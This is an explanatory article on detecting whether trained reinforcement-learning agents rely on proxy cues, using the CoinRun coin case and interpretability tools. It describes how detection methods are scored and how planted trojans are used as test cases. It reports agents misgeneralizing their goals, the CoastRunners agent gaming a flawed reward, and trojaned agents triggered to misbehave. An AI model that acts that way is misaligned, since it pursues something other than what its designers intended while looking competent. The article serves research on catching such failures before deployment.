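# Detecting Reliance on Proxy Features in Trained Agents Before Deployment

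## Proxy features and the agents known to have learned them

Detecting reliance on proxy features means finding out, before a trained agent is put to use, whether it follows a cue that merely accompanied its intended goal in training. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. An episode ends when the agent reaches an end state or runs out of time, and then a new one starts. Training adjusts the agent to make its total reward per episode as high as possible. The total usually counts later rewards for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward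 of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a detour that delays the reward lowers the total.

An agent's policy maps observations to actions. Many agents also have a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that in these "actor-critic" methods, the actor (another name for the policy) chooses actions, the critic evaluates their long-term consequences, and the actor uses those evaluations to improve during training.

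An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it meets in training and how often each one occurs. A kind of situation it did not meet is out of distribution. Researchers who train agents on games often widen the training distribution by having a program generate levels at random. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 such games in which the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image and has 15 possible actions. The researchers were concerned that agents memorize their training levels. Agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. But random generation does not address reliance on a feature that stays the same in every level.

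Suppose the designers want an agent to collect a coin and reward it for doing so, and the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. Collecting the coin is the intended goal. The direction "right" is a proxy feature, a cue that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not later. An agent relies on a proxy feature to the extent that changing the feature, while holding the intended goal fixed, changes the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization.

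### The four standard cases

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and later work still relies on their examples. They modified games from Procgen and trained actor-critic agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. That number of levels is ten times the most that Cobbe and colleagues found necessary, so memorization is unlikely to explain the failure.

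In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to a random accessible spot, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Hand-picked videos on the *Goal Misgeneralization* website show such an agent skillfully dodging monsters and obstacles until the episode times out with no reward.

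The agents relied heavily on the proxy but did not completely ignore the coin. Even a policy that cannot see the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an invisible coin would go uncollected. Their trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that. Because reliance can be partial, any detector that gives a yes-or-no answer needs a threshold for how much reliance counts.

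The same pattern appeared in the first of their two mazes, where a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers placed it at random, the mouse still went to that corner.

In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a different place each time. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its old target, but not both. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Training was consistent with both goals, so this counts as misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

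In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to outweigh colour. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a given colour and shape, then gave them pairs of objects to choose between in 276 test environments. Both teams used convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) and the same training algorithm, so the difference probably lies in details such as which colours and shapes were used. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, but their result is reason enough to distrust any rule of thumb about which cue an agent will learn.

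In keys and chests, an environment that Matthew Barnett first suggested in 2019, the proxy never matched the goal exactly, unlike in the other cases. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which can open one chest, and only opened chests earn reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio in the test mazes. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent encounters keys more often than rewards.

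In all four cases, the researchers' description of the proxy is a hypothesis, and other descriptions may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it every time it got there (n = 114). The critic, however, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies, so someone who examined only the critic could misidentify the proxy behind the agent's behaviour.

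### Why training behaviour leaves the goal open

If two goals lead to the same actions in training, it is impossible to tell from an agent's behavior there which one it has learned. The table lists some CoinRun situations and the action each goal would lead to.

| Situation | "Reach the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: start of the level | Run right | Run right |
| Training: obstacle ahead | Jump over it to the right | Jump over it to the right |
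| Training: enemy approaching from the right | Dodge it, then run right | Dodge it, then run right |
| Training: coin one step away, at the end wall | Step right | Step right |
| Test: coin on a ledge overhead | Jump up to the ledge | Run right |
| Test: coin behind the agent | Turn back | Run right |

A million more training episodes would only add rows like the first four, where the two columns match. New levels from the same generator would have the same problem. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels and testing on new ones from the full distribution, which is a sound check for memorization. But if the coin is always on the right, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that goes right would both pass the test.

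Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the goals have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that training covers. Suppose a training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training, and a second goal agrees with the intended one there but diverges badly from it elsewhere. An agent that is optimal for the second goal everywhere is also optimal for the intended goal in training, so the method may return it. This result shows only that an agent can learn the wrong goal. The likelihood depends on which solutions the network and training algorithm tend to produce, and partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy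 is simpler or provides more frequent feedback, and the failures they observed recurred across several random seeds.

The problem can arise even if the two goals conflict on some training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training sets in which a small share α of the levels are "distinguishing", meaning that pursuing the proxy there reduces reward. If the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average reward is therefore within α of the best possible, or within 0.01 if one level in a hundred is distinguishing. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best, so it can produce the proxy-following agent if α is no larger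 than ε.

Their experiments support this. In a grid-world version of the cheese maze, standard training on randomly drawn levels kept producing corner-seeking agents until roughly a tenth of the levels had the cheese outside the corner. Knowing that training included a few counterexamples therefore gives a developer little assurance that the agent hasn't learned the proxy.

### Wrong rewards, wrong goals and plain incompetence

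A badly written reward can produce similar-looking failures. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the well-known case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers rewarded the agent for its score and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found that it could score points without finishing the course by circling among targets that kept reappearing, and its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players. The agent maximized the reward it was given, so the fault lay in the reward, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct because only the coin earned anything.

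Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a wrong reward scores well on that reward while it misbehaves, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly on its training reward. A developer who kept measuring reward after deployment would therefore miss the CoastRunners failure and notice the CoinRun one, but only once the agent was already in use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the two problems goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and uses the coin agent to illustrate the second. The word "proxy" is used in both. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes research on reward hacking, where a proxy reward is the flawed measure that the agent optimizes in place of the true one. A proxy feature, by contrast, is one that the agent picked up from the training environment and that the designers never put in the reward.

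Reliance on a proxy should also be distinguished from simple incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. During training, the agent could copy an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost the ability to navigate and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included those penalties and doing nothing would have scored about zero. An agent that keeps its skills but follows a proxy can thus do more damage than an incompetent one, with fewer outward signs that anything is wrong.

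The two 2022 papers define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues, who also devised a formal test, require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, because otherwise, they argue, the failure is one of capability. Both definitions are based on behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state explicitly that theirs does not require the network to represent a goal internally. Detection methods that search inside the network for "the goal" may therefore find only features that happen to drive the agent's actions.

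In recent work, Brown and Young try to predict what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar environments from its training history alone. Their agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the held-out pairs. They also found that when an agent trained on two tasks in sequence, values from the first task persisted after the second, so developers who look for proxies only in the last stage of training may miss some. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a related problem in language models that use software tools, which can learn to call a tool because of superficial cues in the prompt, whether or not the task needs it.

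Training scores don't show whether an agent follows the proxy feature or the intended goal, so a developer has to use other methods to find out before deployment. One is to inspect the policy's internal features, weights or rules to learn what it responds to. A saliency map, for example, is a heatmap over the input that shows which parts most affect an output of the network. Another method is to alter the environment so that the proxy feature and the intended goal are separated, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin, and see which one the agent follows.

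## How a detection method is scored

A developer who inspects an agent or tests it in altered environments eventually has to decide whether it relies on a proxy feature. For scoring purposes, the method either flags the agent as faulty or clears it as sound. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Agent relies on a proxy | Agent is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Method flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| Method clears it | Miss | Correct clearance |

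Four measures summarize the counts:

- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)
- False-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct clearances)
- Accuracy = (hits + correct clearances) / all agents
- Share of flags that are right = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Machine-learning papers often call the hit rate "recall" and the share of flags that are right "precision".

Accuracy and precision depend on how common faulty agents are, as well as on the method. Suppose that 20 out of 100 agents rely on a proxy, and that a method has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. It flags 16 of the 20 faulty agents and 24 of the 80 sound ones, so its precision is only 40%. It clears the other 60 agents, of which 4 are faulty. A flag raises the chance that an agent is faulty from 20% to 40%, and a clearance lowers it to about 7%. The method's accuracy is 72%, lower than the 80% a developer would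 get by clearing every agent.

If a share p of agents are faulty, the hit rate is h and the false-alarm rate is f, then precision, the share of flags that are correct, is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). The method above would have a precision of 73% if half of all agents were faulty, but only 12% if one in twenty were. Test sets often contain a far larger share of faulty models than a developer would expect to encounter. For example, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 image classifiers with a planted cue and 100 without. An even split is sensible for measuring both error rates, but precision measured on such a set would be too high for settings where faulty models are rarer.

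### What small samples allow

A method that raises no false alarms in a small test may still have a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of clearing all n sound agents is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Sound agents tested, no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
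|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A method must be tested on 59 sound agents without a false alarm before the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate falls below 5%. Similarly, if a method catches the only faulty agent in a test, the 95% lower bound on its hit rate is just 5%.

The formula assumes that the agents are independent, which in practice means training each one separately. Running more episodes with the same agent doesn't increase the sample size. For example, the 114 runs in which Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent passed through the permeable wall are good evidence about that agent's behaviour, but they count as only one agent when scoring a detection method.

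### Where the ground truth comes from

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which agents are faulty, and one way to know is to plant a misleading cue in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of every child in one age group, then trained a classifier to estimate age. A classifier may not use an available cue, so they also checked that adding the tag to other images changed the prediction.

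Researchers can plant a cue in a reinforcement-learning agent by changing the reward. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, studied "trojans", which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several such agents. One agent normally earned reward by crossing a grid to a green square, but once it had seen five lava squares in the shape of a cross, it earned reward only by stepping into that lava. Developers still have to test whether the trained agent behaves as intended. In *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), an agent playing the game Boxing had to average more than 50 points in normal games and less than −50 in games with the trigger. The finished agent averaged 52.22 and −62.69.

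These agents are an imperfect stand-in for agents that learn a proxy by themselves. A trojaned agent is given a separate reward for misbehaving when the trigger appears, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward was correct throughout. A detector might pick up traces of that separate reward and fail on an agent that never had one. Similarly, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and that a model trained to give wrong answers on cue may just be executing a conditioned response. Distinguishing deception from a conditioned response requires seeing how the model behaves in related counterfactual scenarios. Reliance on a proxy is easier to label because its definition refers only to behaviour, not to beliefs or intentions, but the label still depends on what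 the agent would do in a different situation.

Planting a cue in some models also doesn't guarantee that the others are free of shortcuts. In 9 of the 12 TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues examined, at least half the teams misjudged the same 4% to 14% of the clean models. They suspect that some of these models had learned shortcuts of their own, like associating cows with grassy backgrounds, but did not establish this. If they are right, some of the recorded false alarms were correct detections of a cue that nobody had planted.

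The alternative to planting is to separate the cue from the goal and observe which one the agent follows. This is the natural way to label agents like those in CoinRun, but testing in altered environments is also one of the detection methods being compared. If the same altered levels provide both the ground truth and the test, the test will by definition have a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, and no inspection method can do better.

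This circularity can make the scores wrong. An agent might go to the coin when the coin is ahead but keep running right when the coin is behind it. If the altered levels only put the coin ahead, the agent is labeled sound, and an inspection method that correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. A fairer comparison would label agents using a wide range of altered levels and many episodes, then score a smaller test on levels chosen independently. Planted cues reduce the circularity but do not remove it, because researchers still alter the model's inputs to confirm that it uses the cue.

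### Interpretability tools and known answers

Inspection often starts with a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activity using only a few features at a time. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so recent work tests these tools on synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activity from features they specify in advance, including correlated and hierarchical ones. Their standard version has 16,384 features. They found a trade-off between precision and recall that depends on how many features the autoencoder uses at once.

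Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on this benchmark. One explained 84% of the variance in the activity, but the average similarity between the true features and their closest learned counterparts was only 0.375, where 1 is a perfect match. The best combination explained 95% and reached 0.825. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic model to check whether scores used on real language models track an autoencoder's true quality.

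This is valuable groundwork, but none of these numbers is a hit rate for proxy detection. A tool might recover every feature in a policy without showing which ones drive its actions.

### Agents, states and explanations

Detection studies also differ in what they count. A developer deciding whether to deploy an agent needs error rates over whole agents. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) does the equivalent for neural networks, counting each network as one hit, miss, false alarm or correct clearance.

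A detector could instead classify individual states (moments in an episode) by whether the agent is following the proxy. If seeking the coin and going right conflict in only 2% of CoinRun states, a detector that never reports a conflict will be 98% accurate but useless.

Cardozo and colleagues score a detection method on single explanations, such as a heatmap for one image. They train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a model with the planted cue, and the score is its accuracy on explanations from unseen models, with 0.5 being chance. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of explanations were classified correctly, which may differ from the share of models the method would judge correctly. A majority vote over many explanations could get every model right if a fifth of each model's explanations are misleading, but more explanations won't help if the misleading ones are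 all the explanations for a fifth of the models.

Some scores, such as the "false alarm measure" in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, measure the similarity between explanations rather than the share of sound models wrongly flagged. Cardozo and colleagues criticize such measures as hard to interpret and to compare across methods.

### Known and unknown cues

Checking whether an agent uses the direction "right" is much easier than checking whether it uses any wrong cue. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the harder task with an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. Developers are often in this position before deployment. If testers already know the cue, the hit rate doesn't measure whether they could have thought of it themselves, so it is likely to overstate how well the method would do without that hint.

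A developer could turn the harder question into many easy ones by testing a long list of candidate cues, but false alarms then accumulate. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the tests are independent, at least one of 20 tests will flag a sound agent 64% of the time. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, addresses this by splitting the data in two. It tests for associations between candidate cues and labels in one part, correcting for the number of tests, and rechecks those that pass in the other.

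*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a related correction to features inside a network. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, to 10% and reports 129 discoveries. This limit applies to flagged features, so it does not give the chance of wrongly flagging a sound agent.

When the cue is unknown, researchers also have to decide what counts as a hit. They can require the method to name the cue or only to report that something is wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 language models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, and the method has to identify the behaviour. An AI investigator examines a model and makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour, even if the other nine are wrong. Since every model in the set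 has a planted behaviour, the benchmark cannot measure a false-alarm rate, and an investigator that flagged every model would not be penalised. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that the models kept some quirks they had before the behaviours were planted, so a guess that counts as wrong may describe something real.

### Thresholds

Because reliance comes in degrees, a detector's score depends on the threshold at which researchers call an agent faulty. For a game-playing agent, the degree might be how much more often it misses the coin when the coin has moved. For a language-model agent, it might be the difference in how often it calls a tool with and without the cue. For example, three agents might follow the proxy in 95%, 50% and 15% of episodes where it conflicts with the goal. A detector that flags only the first catches every faulty agent if the threshold is 90%, but only one of three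 if it is 10%.

Adebayo and colleagues avoid borderline cases by using two cut-offs. They call a model "spurious" if adding the cue changes its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it does so less than 10% of the time. Excluding the models in between makes the labels more trustworthy, but those models are probably the hardest to judge, so the measured error rates are likely to be lower than a developer would see.

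Most detectors produce a number rather than a verdict, and so need a threshold of their own. Lowering it catches more faulty agents but flags more sound ones. Here is how this could play out for the 100 agents in the earlier example, with illustrative numbers:

| Detector's threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right | Faulty agents among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 5% | 10 of 14 | 10 of 86 |
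| Medium | 80% | 30% | 16 of 40 | 4 of 60 |
| Low | 95% | 70% | 19 of 75 | 1 of 25 |

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. TrojAI eventually adopted ROC-AUC as its main measure. It had started with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a trojan resulted in a loss of 6.9, while giving it 0.9 resulted in a loss of 2.3, even though both are false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. Teams responded by adjusting their probabilities. In one round, the detector with the best cross-entropy gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92, but another submission from the same team had a higher ROC-AUC (0.992 against 0.958).

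Reese and colleagues report average ROC-AUCs of 0.989, 0.947 and 0.950 for three rounds with reinforcement-learning agents. These averages are high, but they include only detectors that met a minimum standard, and the agents had planted trojans rather than proxies they had learned on their own. ROC-AUC also summarizes performance across all thresholds, so two detectors with the same value can have very different false-alarm rates at the threshold a developer picks.

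One option is to set the threshold using sound models alone. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* does something similar by assuming a statistical distribution for its scores and flagging only models beyond the 99.9th percentile. If sound models follow that distribution, about one in a thousand of them will be flagged by mistake, but this does not determine the hit rate. The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on what the developer does with flagged agents. A low threshold is reasonable if they only undergo more tests, but would be expensive if each one had to be retrained.

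## The CoinRun agent, inspected before its failure was known

In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton trained a CoinRun agent, closely examined what its network had learned and published the model. No one had yet reported that such agents ignore the coin. The next year, another group ran the model on levels where the coin was in a different place. Hilton's team could not have been influenced by knowing about the failure, so the case fairly represents what a developer might see before deployment.

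### The first inspection

Hilton's team trained the agent for about 2 billion timesteps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues later trained theirs, after which it failed only about one level in 200. Its network had no memory and received a single 64 by 64 pixel image at each step. The shades of two small squares in the image's top left corner gave the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. The image passed through five convolutional layers and then three more layers, the last of which had ten outputs. Nine set the probabilities of the nine actions, and the tenth was the critic's estimate of future reward. Only the coin earned reward, so this estimate was roughly the chance of finishing the level, discounted slightly for delay.

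The team wanted to know which things in the image raised or lowered the critic's estimate. They started with attribution, which divides an output of a network among the parts that produced it. They divided it among the units of the third convolutional layer, where they had found features that matched objects in the game. At each position in the image this layer has 32 channels, numbers that rise when the network finds some pattern there. Let a stand for all of these numbers and F(a) for the critic's estimate computed from them. The method, integrated gradients, scales a up from zero to its actual value and averages the sensitivity of F to each number along the way:

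contribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ at αa, for α from 0 to 1)

The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the estimate for this image and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero. The team called positive contributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

This gives 32 contributions for every position in every image, too many to read. The second step, non-negative matrix factorization, condensed them. The team sampled a few thousand images from play and put the contributions in a table, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. The factorization approximates the table as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One lists a handful of features, each a fixed mixture of channels, and the other gives the amount of each feature in each row. Features therefore cannot cancel one another, which tends to produce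 recognizable parts. Since some contributions are negative, the team entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows.

The researchers named each feature by looking at the image patches where it was strongest. One feature detected coins, and others detected buzzsaws (stationary obstacles that kill the agent), enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. As one would expect, the contributions were usually positive for coins and negative for hazards.

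The method also found errors. At one moment, the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

### The same model with the coin moved

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper behind the four standard cases, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) showed that their own CoinRun agents ran past a relocated coin. They also ran Hilton's published model on the altered levels to check that this behavior was not peculiar to their agents. Hilton's model also ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, unless it bumped into the coin by accident. They gave no rate for this model, so the result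 shows that it relied on the proxy but not how much.

Hilton's team inspected the agent to understand what the network had learned and why it sometimes failed. They did not set out to decide whether it relied on a proxy, and they never concluded that it did not, so the inspection would not count as a miss in scoring a detector. But it was a miss in a sense that matters to a developer, because skilled researchers spent a lot of effort on a faulty agent and the most natural reading of their results was that it valued coins.

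The method doesn't justify that reading. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic's estimate is the smaller of 1 and c + w, where c is 1 if the network detects a coin and w is 1 if it detects the end wall. With both present, integrated gradients gives each a contribution of 0.5. Removing only the coin leaves the estimate at 1, because the wall is enough. The contributions correctly divide up the estimate for an image that contains both objects, but they don't predict the estimate when only one is present.

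Hilton's team had noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. They gave this as an example when discussing why some contributions had an unexpected sign. Their best guess was that features which always occur together can share credit in arbitrary ways. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, for the same total. They offered this as a caution about reading attributions, not as a warning about the agent's behaviour.

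Another possible clue was that the coin feature also responded strongly to the speed square when the agent was moving right at full speed. The team's explanation was that a feature can detect unrelated things in different parts of the image, and since the speed squares never move, the network could use the same feature for both. That may well be right. Even with hindsight, this overlap is weak evidence that the agent would ignore a coin.

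An agent that sought the coin might have looked the same as this one, since it would presumably have a coin feature with positive contributions too. If so, a developer who finds such a feature learns almost nothing about which kind of agent they have. Hilton's team had no coin-seeking agent to compare with, so the case gives no false-alarm rate.

### A second inspection, with the answer known

Koch and Langosco's group then applied the 2020 tools to levels with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate. The single clean coin feature was also gone. Instead, the strongest examples for several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on the coin's surroundings, and the group called these results somewhat inconclusive.

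Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several objections to the new analysis. The altered levels came from the Procgen version of CoinRun, which lacks the speed squares, while the model was trained on the original version. The inputs therefore differed from its training data more than the group had realized, and this alone might have changed the attributions. This is a serious problem for the attribution results, but probably not for the behavioural result, because agents trained and tested on the Procgen version also ignored the coin.

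He also pointed out that the group had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to compute their contributions, so the old coin feature might still have contributed, but too little to be chosen. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions on altered ones would show whether it had. If the coin feature did contribute less, he thought it was probably both because the early layers detected a relocated coin less strongly and because the later layers gave that detection less weight.

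His last objection was that the example patches show only the inputs where a feature is strongest, so a feature that gives coins a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples. The 2020 analysis had the same problem with a feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Every example contained a buzzsaw, but in play the feature often responded to platforms without one. Coins may therefore appear to be spread over several features partly because of how the researchers displayed those features.

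A simpler measurement gave clearer results. The group plotted the critic's estimate over one full episode with the coin moved. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose much more when the agent was about to reach the far right wall.

Koch and colleagues also made heatmaps for their own agent, using the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to each pixel. The end wall stood out on both ordinary and altered levels, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. The gradients' signs were hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to be good for the agent, so the group looked only at the size of the effect. They concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat. This is some evidence of the failure, but they already knew about it. A developer who did not might reasonably have taken the wall for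 a landmark that helps the agent find the coin.

### The critic and the policy learned different proxies

All of these maps described the critic. Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with and without a coin on 950 images. Their permeable-wall test showed that the policy ran straight past the spot where the critic's estimate was highest.

Training explains how this can happen. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin 100 steps away is worth 90% of its full value and a coin 10 steps away is worth 99%. The critic's estimate should therefore rise as the agent approaches the end of the level, and the wall is a reliable sign that the end is near. The policy only needed to run right and dodge hazards. In training, the wall was solid and the episode ended at the coin, so nothing penalized a policy that would have kept going. The critic and the policy therefore both performed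 well in training while using different cues.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why the actor and critic need different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. To act well, it only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but to predict future reward, it needs to know how many parts are left. A map of the critic would therefore highlight the parts still waiting on the line, although a good policy would ignore them.

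Garcin and colleagues then measured this in agents trained on the Procgen games. Agents often process images with one shared network that splits into policy and critic only near the output. The researchers compared these with agents that had a separate network for each. With the standard training algorithm, separation increased information about the agent's actions by 23% in the policy's network and reduced it by 48% in the critic's. Information about which training level the agent was in fell by 20% in the policy's network and rose by 35% in the critic's. A critic's map may therefore exaggerate how much the policy depends on details of particular levels.

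The policy and the critic are not independent, however. Information about future reward rose by 37% in the separated policy network, even though it was not trained to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's influence on training, which leads the agent to collect experience containing more of this information. So what the critic has learned gives some evidence about the policy, but only weak evidence about which cue drives a particular action.

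Both CoinRun agents had shared networks. In Hilton's agent, the policy and critic separated only at the final layer, so the difference between these two outputs must come largely from how each used the same features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the critic's training signal dominates in a shared network, the features may become good for predicting reward but poor for improving the policy. A feature found in the shared layers is available to the policy, but the policy may not use it.

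The 2020 team concentrated on the critic. Their method can also be applied to the policy's outputs, which is an obvious remedy but might still miss a proxy like "go right". Integrated gradients accounts only for the difference between an output and its value when the layer's activations are zero. If the policy's default is to run right and it uses visual features mainly to decide when to jump, that default is part of the baseline, and the method will not attribute it to any object in the image. This is an inference from how the method works; neither group tested it.

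### Removing a feature from the network

Hilton's team also checked some of their features against behaviour. If a feature detects buzzsaws and the policy uses it, deleting it should make the agent run into buzzsaws. They edited the next layer's weights so that it could no longer receive the feature. With v as the feature's direction among the 32 channels, the edit multiplies the layer's input by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes the part along v and leaves the rest unchanged. In a second copy of the network, they removed the feature for enemies moving left in the same way. They ran each version on 10,000 levels, and also tested the original agent with the buzzsaws made invisible.

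| Agent and game | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised buzzsaw failures from 37 levels to 1,276 without raising any other kind. Removing the other feature also caused some failures at enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These results are much stronger evidence than a heatmap because they show that the policy used features the team had found by studying the critic. The critic's map was therefore a useful guide to how the policy handled buzzsaws, though it was misleading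 about the coin.

But the edit was only partly effective. Making buzzsaws invisible raised failures by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by 12.39, or about 39% as much. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The team could increase the edit's effect to about 50% by repeating the procedure, but could go no further without damaging the agent's other abilities. An inspector who finds a feature for an object may therefore have found less than half of what the agent uses to respond to it.

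Both published edits concerned hazards. Removing the coin feature would have helped test for reliance on a proxy, because an agent that depended on seeing the coin should finish fewer levels without that feature. If failures had not increased, that would have been suspicious but far from conclusive. The policy might have detected coins in other ways, as it did buzzsaws, or it might have sought the coin when it could see it and otherwise run to the end of the level, where the coin was anyway. Moving the coin away from the end avoids both problems.

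### Training variety and readable features

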